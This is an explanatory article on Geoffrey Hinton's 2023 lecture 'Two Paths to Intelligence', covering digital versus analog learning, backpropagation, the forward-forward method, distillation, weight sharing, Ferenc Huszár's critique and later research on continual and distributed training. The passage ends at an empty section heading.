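# Geoffrey Hinton's lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence"

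## What was the lecture, and what did it cover?

"Two Paths to Intelligence" is a lecture on artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in Cambridge, England, on 25 May 2023, and again on 10 June as the closing talk of a conference in Beijing. Hinton compared two ways for a physical system to learn. A brain stores what it learns in its own living tissue, while many digital computers can run exact copies of the same program and pool what each copy learns. He concluded that digital computers are probably far better at acquiring knowledge, that machines may therefore soon become more intelligent than people, and that they might then take control.

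Hinton has worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, since he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, he recalled in an interview on the history of AI at the university (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). He helped introduce backpropagation, the standard method for training these networks. In 2012, two of his students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success led much of the field to adopt his approach. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

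From 2013 he also worked half time for Google. He left at the end of April 2023, and the news came out in early May. Accounts of his reasons differ in emphasis. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that Hinton, then 75, had retired to speak more freely. A year later Hinton told Galanos that he had left "because I was old" and had used the occasion to warn about AI, above all about the threat to human existence, which many people were dismissing as science fiction. MIT Sloan reported both his age and a change of mind about digital intelligence as reasons. These accounts are compatible. His age was reason enough to retire, and his change of mind explains why he spent the following weeks giving warnings.

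### The occasions

The university's Department of Engineering hosted the Cambridge lecture with two research centres that study the long-term effects of technology, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme Centre's event notice, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), advertised a talk on the risks of AI. Hinton's abstract in the notice is almost entirely about computation. He only implied danger, in the last sentence, where he wrote that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". The following evening he gave an interview at King's College, where he had been an undergraduate, according to King's E-Lab's *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI* (2023).

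In Beijing, Hinton spoke to a different kind of audience, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The conference draws so many leading names that it is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in 2023, some of them online. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum on AI safety by video on 10 June, and Hinton closed it. Hinton must also have spoken remotely, since Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes his appearance in Shanghai in July 2025 as his first visit to China to speak at a public event.

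A third talk can cause confusion. On 10 July 2023 Hinton gave a keynote in Toronto to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, under the same title but with a different abstract. There Hinton (2023), in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, promised a short history of neural language models and a discussion of whether they understand what they say. He also meant to speculate on how a brain might implement something like a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The differences between digital and biological intelligence, which fill the whole Cambridge abstract, take up half a sentence. By November he had reworked the Cambridge abstract for a talk at MIT under a new title, Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

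### Neural networks and the two kinds of computation

A neural network consists of connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a weight, which is an adjustable number. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a small further step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a language model, the first layer receives text as numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The network stores what it learns in its weights, and programmers do not write this knowledge in. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes the brain in a similar way, as changing its networks of neurons with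 every action and thought.

Training means changing the weights, a little at a time, so that the network's errors shrink. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights 0.5 and 0.25. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, and the error is measured as half the square of the gap, the error is 0.5. Calculus shows that the slope of the error for each weight, or how fast the error changes as that weight changes, is (output − right answer) × that weight's input. The slopes here are −1 and −2. Both are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and the weight with the larger input has twice the effect. Raising each weight by a tenth of the size of its slope makes the weights 0.6 and 0.45, which raises the output to 1.5 and reduces the error to 0.125. A training program repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

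In a network with many layers, the slopes are harder to find because a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. One could change that weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the error, but this takes a separate run for every weight, and large models have many billions. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. It first calculates how the error depends on the last layer, then uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and so on. It needs an accurate account of what every unit computed on the way forward, and this requirement becomes important when the hardware is not digital.

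Most of Hinton's colleagues in Edinburgh thought such networks were a waste of time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and many people concluded that deeper networks were limited too. Hinton told Galanos that the critics wanted a learning procedure that was certain to find the answer, and that nobody ever found one: "we just found an algorithm that would find pretty good solutions".

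A digital computer stores numbers as exact bits. Its circuits must push each transistor firmly on or off, which uses energy, but the same program then gives the same result on any suitable machine. An analog computer represents each number with a continuous physical quantity. *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence* (Dai, 2024) retells Hinton's example, which is the operation that neural networks perform most often, multiplying a list of unit outputs by a table of weights. A voltage V represents each output, and a conductance G, the ease with which a component lets current through, represents each weight. The current through a component is then G × V, and currents that meet in one wire add up, so the total is G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … without any digital arithmetic. But no two components behave exactly alike, so weights that suit one device will be slightly wrong for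 the next.

### The belief Hinton gave up

For most of his career, Hinton thought that brains learned better than digital networks. Evolution had refined the brain's unknown learning procedure over millions of years, and backpropagation seemed crude by comparison. So he expected AI models to improve as researchers made them more like brains, and much of his own work had that aim. On this view, machines more intelligent than people were far off because building them would require a better understanding of the brain.

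In early 2023 Hinton stopped believing this. Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema*, connects the "epiphany" with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 that March. Hinton has put more weight on copying. In a 2024 newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets, he said he had realised that AI models could act as "hive minds", each passing on to the others what it had learnt, and that this made him think they "may be a better form of intelligence". He therefore changed his mind both because language models had become good enough to change his opinion of how well machines can reason, as O'Brien reported in May, and because digital copies could share knowledge in a way that brains cannot.

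Hinton came to the comparison by studying brain-like analog hardware. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he told the Beijing audience that he had started this work in order to run large language models, and especially to train them, on much less energy. Such hardware does use less energy, but what it learns can't be copied exactly to another device, and nobody had a training method for it that worked as well as backpropagation. Hinton came to think more highly of digital intelligence and became less confident that evolution must have found something better, though he had neither made nor claimed a new discovery about how the brain learns.

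### The course of the lecture

Hinton began the lecture with the principle that software should be separable from hardware. He said that abandoning it would allow engineers to build cheap, low-power analog machines, but would lead to what he called mortal computation, in which the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Such machines need a learning method that does not depend on an exact model of their own circuits, and he outlined one candidate, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which does not use backpropagation's backward pass. Synced called its results on two standard sets of small test images impressive. Hinton was more reserved in the Cambridge abstract, reprinted in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), where he wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

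Hinton then discussed how knowledge passes from one learner to another. A mortal machine can teach only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which AI researchers call distillation. Identical digital copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes in their weights. His main conclusion came from this contrast.

Hinton then discussed large language models, digital systems that already hold a great deal of human knowledge even though they acquired it by distillation, which is slow. They learn from people by predicting the next word of what people have written. According to Dai, Hinton suggested that GPT-4 probably knows a thousand times more than any one person. This is an order-of-magnitude guess about breadth of knowledge, and a system with that breadth can still reason worse than an expert. Hinton expected models that also take in images and video, or that act on the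 physical world, to learn faster still.

Hinton then discussed superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people across most kinds of thinking, and his fear that people would misuse such systems or lose control of them. He said the comparison of biological with digital intelligence was the one part of the subject on which he was qualified to speak. In Beijing, too, he was modest, describing his main contribution as the opinion that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think. He therefore spoke about power and politics as a worried and well-informed citizen, without the expertise he brought to learning, a field he had helped to build.

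Hinton also claimed, knowing it would be controversial, that a chatbot with a camera could have subjective experience. His argument rests on how people use that phrase. Someone who has taken LSD may report the subjective experience of pink elephants. In Hinton's view, they are telling other people what would have to be in the world for their perception to be correct, not describing objects made of special mental stuff in an inner theatre. Suppose a prism, placed in front of the chatbot's camera without its knowledge, makes it give the wrong location for an object. Once it learns of the prism, it could say that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. It would then be using the words as people do. Hinton added that when a chatbot mistook him for a teenage girl, it was natural to say that it "thought" he was one, in the ordinary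 sense of the word. The argument works only if his analysis of the phrase leaves nothing out. A critic who holds that seeing pink elephants also feels like something can accept that the chatbot speaks correctly and still doubt that it feels anything. The prism example cannot settle this disagreement, because it tests only what the chatbot reports. Hinton has not softened the claim. At a later talk he again attributed the disagreement to other people's mistaken analysis of the term, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, and he was still using the prism example in 2025, as University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton’s lecture on AI* (2025) recounts. His argument about learning does not depend on this claim, since a machine could learn more than people do whether or not it experiences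 anything.

### The surviving record

The Cambridge lecture is better documented. Both research centres published the full abstract and put the recording online. Dai's summary is a useful topic-by-topic guide to the lecture, but it contains the phrase "As discussed in our previous conversation", which suggests that a chatbot drafted at least part of it. The recording is the better source where the two differ.

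The main written source for the Beijing lecture is Synced's conference report, which quotes Hinton at some length but not always accurately. It quotes him as saying that bad actors will want to use superintelligent systems for "manipulating electrodes". He must have said "electorates", since he immediately goes on to mention the United States and winning wars. The report also quotes Altman as calling for "API governance" when he plainly meant AI, which looks like a similar mishearing. It prints one passage of Hinton's twice and gives his age as 76, six months before he turned 76. Its quotations are reliable evidence of what Hinton argued in Beijing, but less reliable for his exact words. The Cambridge recording helps check the wording where the two talks overlap, though he may have phrased things differently sixteen days later.

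## Why did Hinton think digital minds would learn more than brains?

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that engineers designed digital computers so that people could tell them exactly what to do. This exactness requires energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets a trained neural network outlast any particular machine, because its weights are just a list of numbers. Someone could store the list on tape, destroy every computer that had ever run the network, build new ones that follow the same instructions and load the numbers back in, and the network would behave as it did before. Hinton calls such knowledge immortal, and at a lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he joked that computer scientists had "solved the problem of resurrection".

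A neural network learns from examples, without anyone telling it what to do step by step, so it may not need every piece of hardware to behave identically. Hinton asked what engineers could gain by giving up that requirement.

### Cheap hardware, and knowledge that dies with it

Analog hardware saves the most when multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. Suppose an analog unit receives two inputs as voltages, 2 volts and 1 volt, through components whose conductances, 0.5 and 0.3, serve as the weights. The currents are 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and they add up to 1.3 in the wire where they meet. (Real chips use far smaller quantities.) A digital unit gets the same total but has to work through the numbers bit by bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit multiplications, plus the additions. Hinton claimed roughly this saving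 in a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

The brain shows how large such savings can be. It runs on about 30 watts, the figure *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence* gives for analog computation. In 2023, a single top-end AI chip could draw 700 watts, and companies train large models on thousands of chips. Analog hardware could also be cheaper to make, since its parts would not have to match. In December 2022, Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, to imagine a toaster that costs a few dollars, runs on a few watts and is as powerful as GPT-3, an early large language model. It would be "remarkably stupid" out of the box and would have to learn about toast from experience.

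A toaster would have to learn for itself because another toaster's weights would not suit it. Suppose an engineer copies the settings of the unit above to a second device, whose components have conductances of 0.45 and 0.33. The same inputs now give a current of 1.23. One small discrepancy may not matter, but a deep network passes each layer's discrepancies on to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, so training on the second device could correct for these discrepancies. The resulting weights would then suit only that device, which makes the computation mortal. A company that wanted a billion such machines to perform a task would have to train each of them separately, which Hinton compared to "having a billion toddlers".

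Hinton thinks brains are mortal in the same way, and he called the idea of uploading oneself to a computer "nonsense". Besides all the connection strengths in someone's brain, a copy would need the complete wiring, the time delays, and the way each neuron responds, which changes with its recent activity and with the chemicals in its local blood supply.

### Learning without a model of the hardware

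Backpropagation does not suit mortal machines. To find how a weight near the input affects the final error, it multiplies the slopes of all the steps in between, which it calculates from a mathematical description of the network. That description is exact for a digital machine but slightly wrong at every layer of an analog device, and the errors multiply. If the description makes each slope 10% too large, the estimate after ten layers is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times too large. In practice some slopes would be too large and others too small, so the weights would change in the wrong proportions and some would change in the wrong direction. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) explains that backpropagation fails altogether if the network contains a "black box", a component that nobody can describe.

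Hinton also doubted that brains could use backpropagation, because it interrupts what the network is doing. Someone watching a video keeps taking in new images and cannot stop after each one to send corrections backwards.

The forward-forward method, which Hinton presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and gives each layer its own target, a number called goodness. One simple choice is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, so a layer with outputs of 1 and 2 has a goodness of 1 + 4 = 5. In the positive pass, the network receives real data and every layer changes its weights to raise its goodness. In the negative pass, it receives false data, such as a picture with the wrong label, and every layer changes its weights to lower its goodness. After many rounds, high goodness is a sign that the data are real. To classify a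 new picture, the network can try each label and choose the one that gives the highest goodness.

This method avoids the need for a description because each layer learns from what happens inside it. When goodness is the sum of a layer's squared outputs, its slope for a given weight is twice the connection's input times the output of the unit it feeds. The device can measure both numbers locally. A layer's learning doesn't depend on what later layers do with its output, so it can still learn when there is an unknown component between it and the next layer. Hinton also suggested that a brain might run its positive passes while awake and its negative passes while asleep. This builds on a proposal by Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison that people dream to get rid of things they tend to believe but shouldn't. Hinton hoped the method would bring him closer to understanding the brain, though he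 told Radical Ventures that he might be the only person who thought so.

The first results were good on a small scale. Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) reported an error rate of 1.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, about the same as backpropagation under similar conditions. It also described the results as competitive on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. But MNIST is easy by modern standards, and success on it is weak evidence about networks a million times larger. In the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hinton claimed only that the method scales much better than reinforcement learning, which learns from a reward for the overall result.

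Hinton's brain-like learning methods worked in small networks but fell behind backpropagation as he made the networks larger. At first he assumed that he had not yet found the right method. Then it occurred to him that backpropagation on digital hardware might be better than anything a brain can do.

### Teaching by imitation

A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by distillation, in which a student learns to copy the teacher's outputs and not its weights. This works even when the two are quite different inside, so it works between analog devices and, in Hinton's view, between people.

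How much the student learns from each example depends on how much of the teacher's output it receives. At Queen's, Hinton illustrated this with a BMW, a garbage truck and a carrot. Suppose the teacher is a network that, given a picture of a BMW, produces these probabilities, and that two students are part-way through their training:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | Error against the bare answer | Error against the teacher's probabilities |
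|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The error here is cross-entropy, the usual measure for such tasks. For each possible answer, it multiplies the target probability by the negative logarithm of the student's probability, then adds up the results. If the student learns only that the right answer is "BMW", the target is 1 for BMW and 0 for the rest. Both students then have the same error, and nothing in the training corrects student B for treating a BMW as more like a carrot than a garbage truck. With the teacher's full probabilities as the target, student B has the larger error, and training moves it towards the teacher's probabilities. The small probabilities therefore carry information about how things resemble one another that the right answer alone does not.

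A language model can give a student model about 32,000 probabilities at every step, one for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. People cannot do this for each other, because a listener hears only the words the speaker chose. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Language models that learn from human writing are limited in the same way, since the text contains only the words the writer chose, not the others the writer might have used.

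Distillation is slow even with the full probabilities. The student can see what its outputs should be, but it must still find weights that produce them, through many small adjustments. It also needs examples from every area the teacher knows about. Hinton said that if he had learned a lot of quantum mechanics and wanted someone else to know it too, he would face "a long painful process", because he could not copy his weights into their brain.

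### Pooling what copies have learned

Identical digital copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, without imitating each other. Suppose a certain weight starts at 0.50 in two copies, which then train on different data. Training would change the weight by +0.10 in the first copy and by −0.02 in the second. The average change is +0.04, so both copies set the weight to 0.54. Averaging the new weights, 0.60 and 0.48, gives the same result. The copies do this for every weight at once, so each also learns from the data that only the other has seen. They are then identical again and can start another round.

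Under the right conditions this is exactly equivalent to training one network on all the data. If g₁ and g₂ are the slopes of the error on the two sets of data, and r is the size of the step, the shared weight becomes

new weight = old weight − r × (g₁ + g₂) / 2.

The average of the two slopes is the slope of the average error, so a single network that studied both sets together would take the same step. This requires both copies to calculate their slopes from the same starting weights, study equal amounts of data and take one plain step before they average. If the amounts differ, the average must weight each copy's change by the number of examples it studied. With 300 examples for the first copy and 100 for the second, the average change would be (300 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.02) / 400 = 0.07.

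Averaging the weights becomes an approximation when the copies take many steps on their own first. In the extreme case, each copy trains alone until its error is as small as possible. Suppose the error on the first copy's data is ½(w − 1)², where w is the weight, and the error on the second's is 2w². The first copy ends at w = 1 and the second at w = 0, so their average is 0.5. But the total error is smallest at w = 0.2, because the second error rises more steeply and should count for more. Frequent averaging keeps the copies close together and this discrepancy small. Many training programs also adjust the step for each weight according to its past slopes, and for an exact match they have to average the slopes before making that adjustment.

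Averaging the weights of networks doesn't work if they learned separately from different random starting points. One network may use its fifth unit to detect edges while another uses its eighth, so the average of their fifth units' weights is meaningless. The problem is worse for brains, because no two have the same wiring or neurons.

Hinton thought a group of digital copies could become very large. At the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023, three weeks before the Cambridge lecture, he described 10,000 copies, each studying a different set of data, according to the automatic transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He said that whenever one copy learns something, "all the others know it". At Queen's he compared this to a thousand students who each take one course and share weights as they go, so that they all learn the content of all thousand courses.

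He has also expressed the advantage as a difference in bandwidth, but his figures vary. In Hobart he said that two digital agents exchange a billion bits when they average their weights, compared with about 100 bits for a sentence, a ratio of ten million. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted by CEO Interviews, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". According to the abstract of a 2025 lecture, in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital networks are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", while at Queen's he said billions. The figure depends on the size of the model and the number of bits counted per weight. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights would send 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, equivalent to 160 billion sentences at 100 bits each.

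These ratios compare message sizes, and they greatly overstate how much useful knowledge the copies share. Suppose each of 10,000 copies reads one 100-bit sentence and then sends all its weights to the others. Each copy sends 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but together they have read only a million bits of new text. Most of what they send repeats what the others already have or specifies tiny changes to a great many weights. A sentence can be short because it relies on what the listener already knows, so "The bridge is closed" may be enough to change a driver's whole route. A fairer measure of the advantage is how much experience each copy gains from the others. With 10,000 copies, each can benefit from 10,000 times as much data as it could have studied alone in the same time, which is still far beyond what people can do.

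### More knowledge in fewer connections

Weight sharing explains how a digital model can learn from so much data. Hinton's other evidence was how much knowledge such a model holds for its size. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while he estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, as Fortune reported in May 2023. Yet his estimates of how much more GPT-4 knew than any one person ranged from hundreds to thousands of times. If a model with 1% of the brain's connections holds a thousand times as much knowledge, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection. Both inputs were rough, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model and there is no agreed unit for measuring what a person knows. Hinton thought the gap was so large that precision hardly mattered. He told Scott Pelley, in an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship,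 that it suggests the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", which he thought might be backpropagation.

At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) panel in October 2023, Hinton answered the objection that brains need far fewer examples to learn, according to a transcript from the institute's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). He said people used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could each learn from a little data, which was unfair to the network because the undergraduate brings years of earlier learning. He said the difference is much smaller when a large language model that has already learned a great deal takes on the same new task.

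Hinton gave several reasons to expect a large store of knowledge to lead to intelligence. At EmTech Digital he compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second would notice trends that are invisible in a small sample, and would have seen many cases of diseases that the first had seen once or never. In Hobart he argued that a network with few connections relative to what it has to learn must find what different subjects have in common, because that takes less room than storing each separately. When he had asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it identified both as chain reactions that grow exponentially, on very different scales of time and energy.

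Hinton thought that in 2023 people were still better at reasoning, but that the gap was closing. He had told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. Its answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. He said this was not the natural solution, but it worked, and he estimated that the model reasoned at the level of an IQ of 80 or 90. A single puzzle is weak evidence for such a score, but it did let him see a program handle time, change and an indirect plan together, in ordinary language, which was very hard for earlier AI systems built from hand-written rules.

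Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably a better form of intelligence than the brain's. In his view, digital minds need so much energy and such precise manufacturing that they could not have evolved by themselves, so a biological intelligence had to come first and build them.

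## Does the argument about learning hold up?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, heard Hinton's talks there and replied within a week in a blog post, *Mortal Komputation* (30 May 2023), questioning two steps in the argument. First, he argued that copies that pool what they learn have an advantage only if each copy learns enough from each experience. Second, he argued that a brain-like method that rivals backpropagation may exist even though Hinton had not found one.

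### How much each copy learns

Huszár gave the example of a person who learns a rule of word order from one sentence. A network in training adjusts its weights only slightly after each example, so it may need thousands of sentences to learn the same rule. In another of his examples, ten thousand physics teachers are only as useful as the learning that happens in each lesson.

Copies can partly make up for slow learning when examples are plentiful, since 10,000 copies can study 10,000 examples at once. But averaging their changes gives a single step in a more reliable direction, which helps less than 10,000 steps in a row, so the copies still have to repeat the process many times. When examples are scarce, as with a firm's new database or a disease with a dozen known patients, extra copies have nothing new to study.

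A trained model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the prompt states the word-order rule, a large language model can follow it at once. This largely answers Huszár's example, and it fits Hinton's reply at MIT that the gap between people and networks shrinks once a network already knows a lot. It is harder for a model to work out an unstated rule and keep using it over many tasks.

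*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder kind of learning on six types of work, including forecasting disease outbreaks and adapting to unfamiliar code. In one task, an AI system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement a system gets from its earlier experience. A system that would score 40 out of 100 without that experience and scores 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

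The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the prompt, gained 25.4% and did better than systems with purpose-built memories. A common failure was to keep relying on an early mistake after feedback had shown it was wrong. These models were from spring 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

Updating a model's weights may add little when its earlier attempts are already in the prompt. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time when it started each task afresh, 49.4% when its earlier attempts were kept in the prompt, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated its weights. With its history in the prompt, the model looked up less information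 but often skipped checks that the new task needed, and the weight updates helped to restore them. The model also made 16 attempts at a time, far more practice than Huszár's single sentence.

### Copies in training and copies in use

Hinton's remark that when one copy learns something "all the others know it" is true of copies that a developer is training together, but not of the copies that people use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers freeze a model's weights before release. Conversations with users therefore do not change them. A developer may collect feedback, train a new version on it and release that version to everyone. This lets released copies pool their experience, but only after a delay, and only the part the developer selects.

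One technical reason for freezing the weights is that training a network on new material alone tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Brains largely avoid this. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi discuss a person who repairs an uneven step on the basement stairs. The person stumbles on the next trip down but is used to the new step by the third or fourth trip, and forgets nothing else.

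Several groups are trying to give language models this ability. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method that updates some of a model's weights while the model is in use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several kinds of methods and finds weaknesses in each. Distillation-based methods built up knowledge steadily but did poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them but was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

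Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who built AlexNet, considers it a major bottleneck, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Released copies can still share text. One copy can write notes on a database, and thousands of others can read them in their prompts. This is the narrow channel that Hinton attributed to people, but it works better between copies because they receive the notes instantly and interpret them with the same background knowledge.

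### Weight sharing over long distances

Developers already use weight sharing to train large models. They usually average after every step, which requires very fast connections. Synchronising less often makes slower connections usable. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), chips training over the internet spend 6.25% of their time on useful computation if they synchronise after every step, and over 97% if they synchronise every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

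Google has measured how much this reduces a model's quality. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion words or pieces of words, using eight copies of the model. Their system divides the weights into 24 groups and synchronises one group at each step, so each weight is synchronised every 24 steps. This used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of conventional training. The model averaged 69.8 on seven text tests, compared with 70.1 for the conventionally trained version, and 58.8 on seven tests with images, compared with 58.7.

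In a second experiment, extra copies shortened training without lowering the model's average text score. Douillard and colleagues used spare chips in other locations to raise the number of copies from 4 to 16 for half of the computation in a training run. If sharing were perfectly efficient, that half would take a quarter of the usual time, and the whole run would take 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 times as long. It took 0.62 times as long, and the average score was 60.7, compared with 60.6 without the extra copies.

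The system also uses what Hinton called immortality. A copy that has been offline can take the current weights from another copy and rejoin the training. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, eight loosely connected copies kept 88% of the computing time useful, compared with 58% for conventional training.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that sharing becomes less effective when copies train alone for longer, because they drift apart. Most published tests are also small by industry standards. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites models of up to 10 billion weights. Eight copies are far fewer than Hinton's 10,000, although each of the eight is a cluster of chips that can hold several copies and average them at every step. Despite these limits, the tests are good evidence that networks can pool learning as he described.

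### Rivals to backpropagation

Huszár's second objection has become stronger since 2023, because several methods now perform nearly as well as backpropagation on particular tasks. One of them, equilibrium propagation, uses a system that settles into a stable state, as an electrical circuit does. The system settles once with only the input applied, then again with its output nudged towards the right answer. The difference between the two states at each connection determines how that connection changes, so learning requires no description of the rest of the network.

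Take again the unit with inputs of 1 and 2, whose output is 1 when the right answer is 2. Backpropagation gives slopes of −1 and −2 for its two weights. With a nudge of strength β, the output settles at

(1 + 2β) / (1 + β),

which is 1.091 when β is 0.1. The shift of 0.091, divided by β and multiplied by each input, gives slopes of −0.91 and −1.82. (They are negative because the output needs to rise.) A nudge of the same strength away from the answer gives −1.11 and −2.22. The averages are −1.01 and −2.02, within about 1% of the exact values.

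In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) applied this two-sided method to a large set of photographs. They ran it on ordinary digital chips and do not know whether physical hardware could run their version efficiently.

In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models in separate blocks of layers. Each block learns from its own prediction of the next word, and no slopes pass between blocks. But backpropagation still runs inside each block, which in their best results contains 12 layers. Each block also predicts through an exact copy of the network's final weights, a copy that mortal hardware could not make.

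In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated analog circuits in which each transistor compares a free state with a nudged one, much as in equilibrium propagation. Their largest circuit had 13,664 transistors and a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols, and it produced grammatical sentences that were not in its training data. The largest physical circuit of this type had only 32 transistors.

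Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues tested a descendant of Hinton's forward-forward method on real memristors in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026). A memristor can store a weight because it keeps the conductance that earlier voltage pulses gave it. The trained devices kept their accuracy for at least a month. However, a digital network did the first stage of image processing, and software calculated the sums for the two-layer network from the measured conductances.

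| | Hardware | Size | Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Digital chips | 2 billion weights | Six language tests | 45.8% correct | 46.1% with backpropagation |
| Kerjan and colleagues | Digital chips | 10 layers | Naming the object in a photograph, with five guesses | 13.23% wrong | 12.2% with backpropagation |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulated analog circuit | 1,247 transistors | Handwritten digits, 8 × 8 pixels | 98.06% correct | About 96% for simple digital classifiers |
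| Renaudineau and colleagues | Real memristors, with some steps in software | Up to 8,064 devices | Telling apart four species of bear | 89.5% correct | 90.0% with backpropagation |

The methods that work on large networks ran on digital chips, and the analog networks are much smaller. The memristor network uses two devices for each weight, so it had at most 4,032 weights. The largest model of Yin and colleagues had about half a million times as many. Analog learning does seem to tolerate imperfect parts. When Pandey and colleagues added mismatched transistors and measurement noise to their simulation, accuracy on the digits fell only to 96.9%. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) also trained a simulated network that computes with light, using only forward passes.

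Backpropagation may not need digital hardware either. The bibliography of *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) includes experiments that ran it inside optical and mechanical networks.

None of this work shows how the brain learns, so Hinton may still be right that backpropagation is the better method. But his failed search is now weaker evidence for that view. His argument about sharing does not depend on backpropagation being better, because analog machines could not average their weights however well they learned.

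### Mortality as a foundation for intelligence

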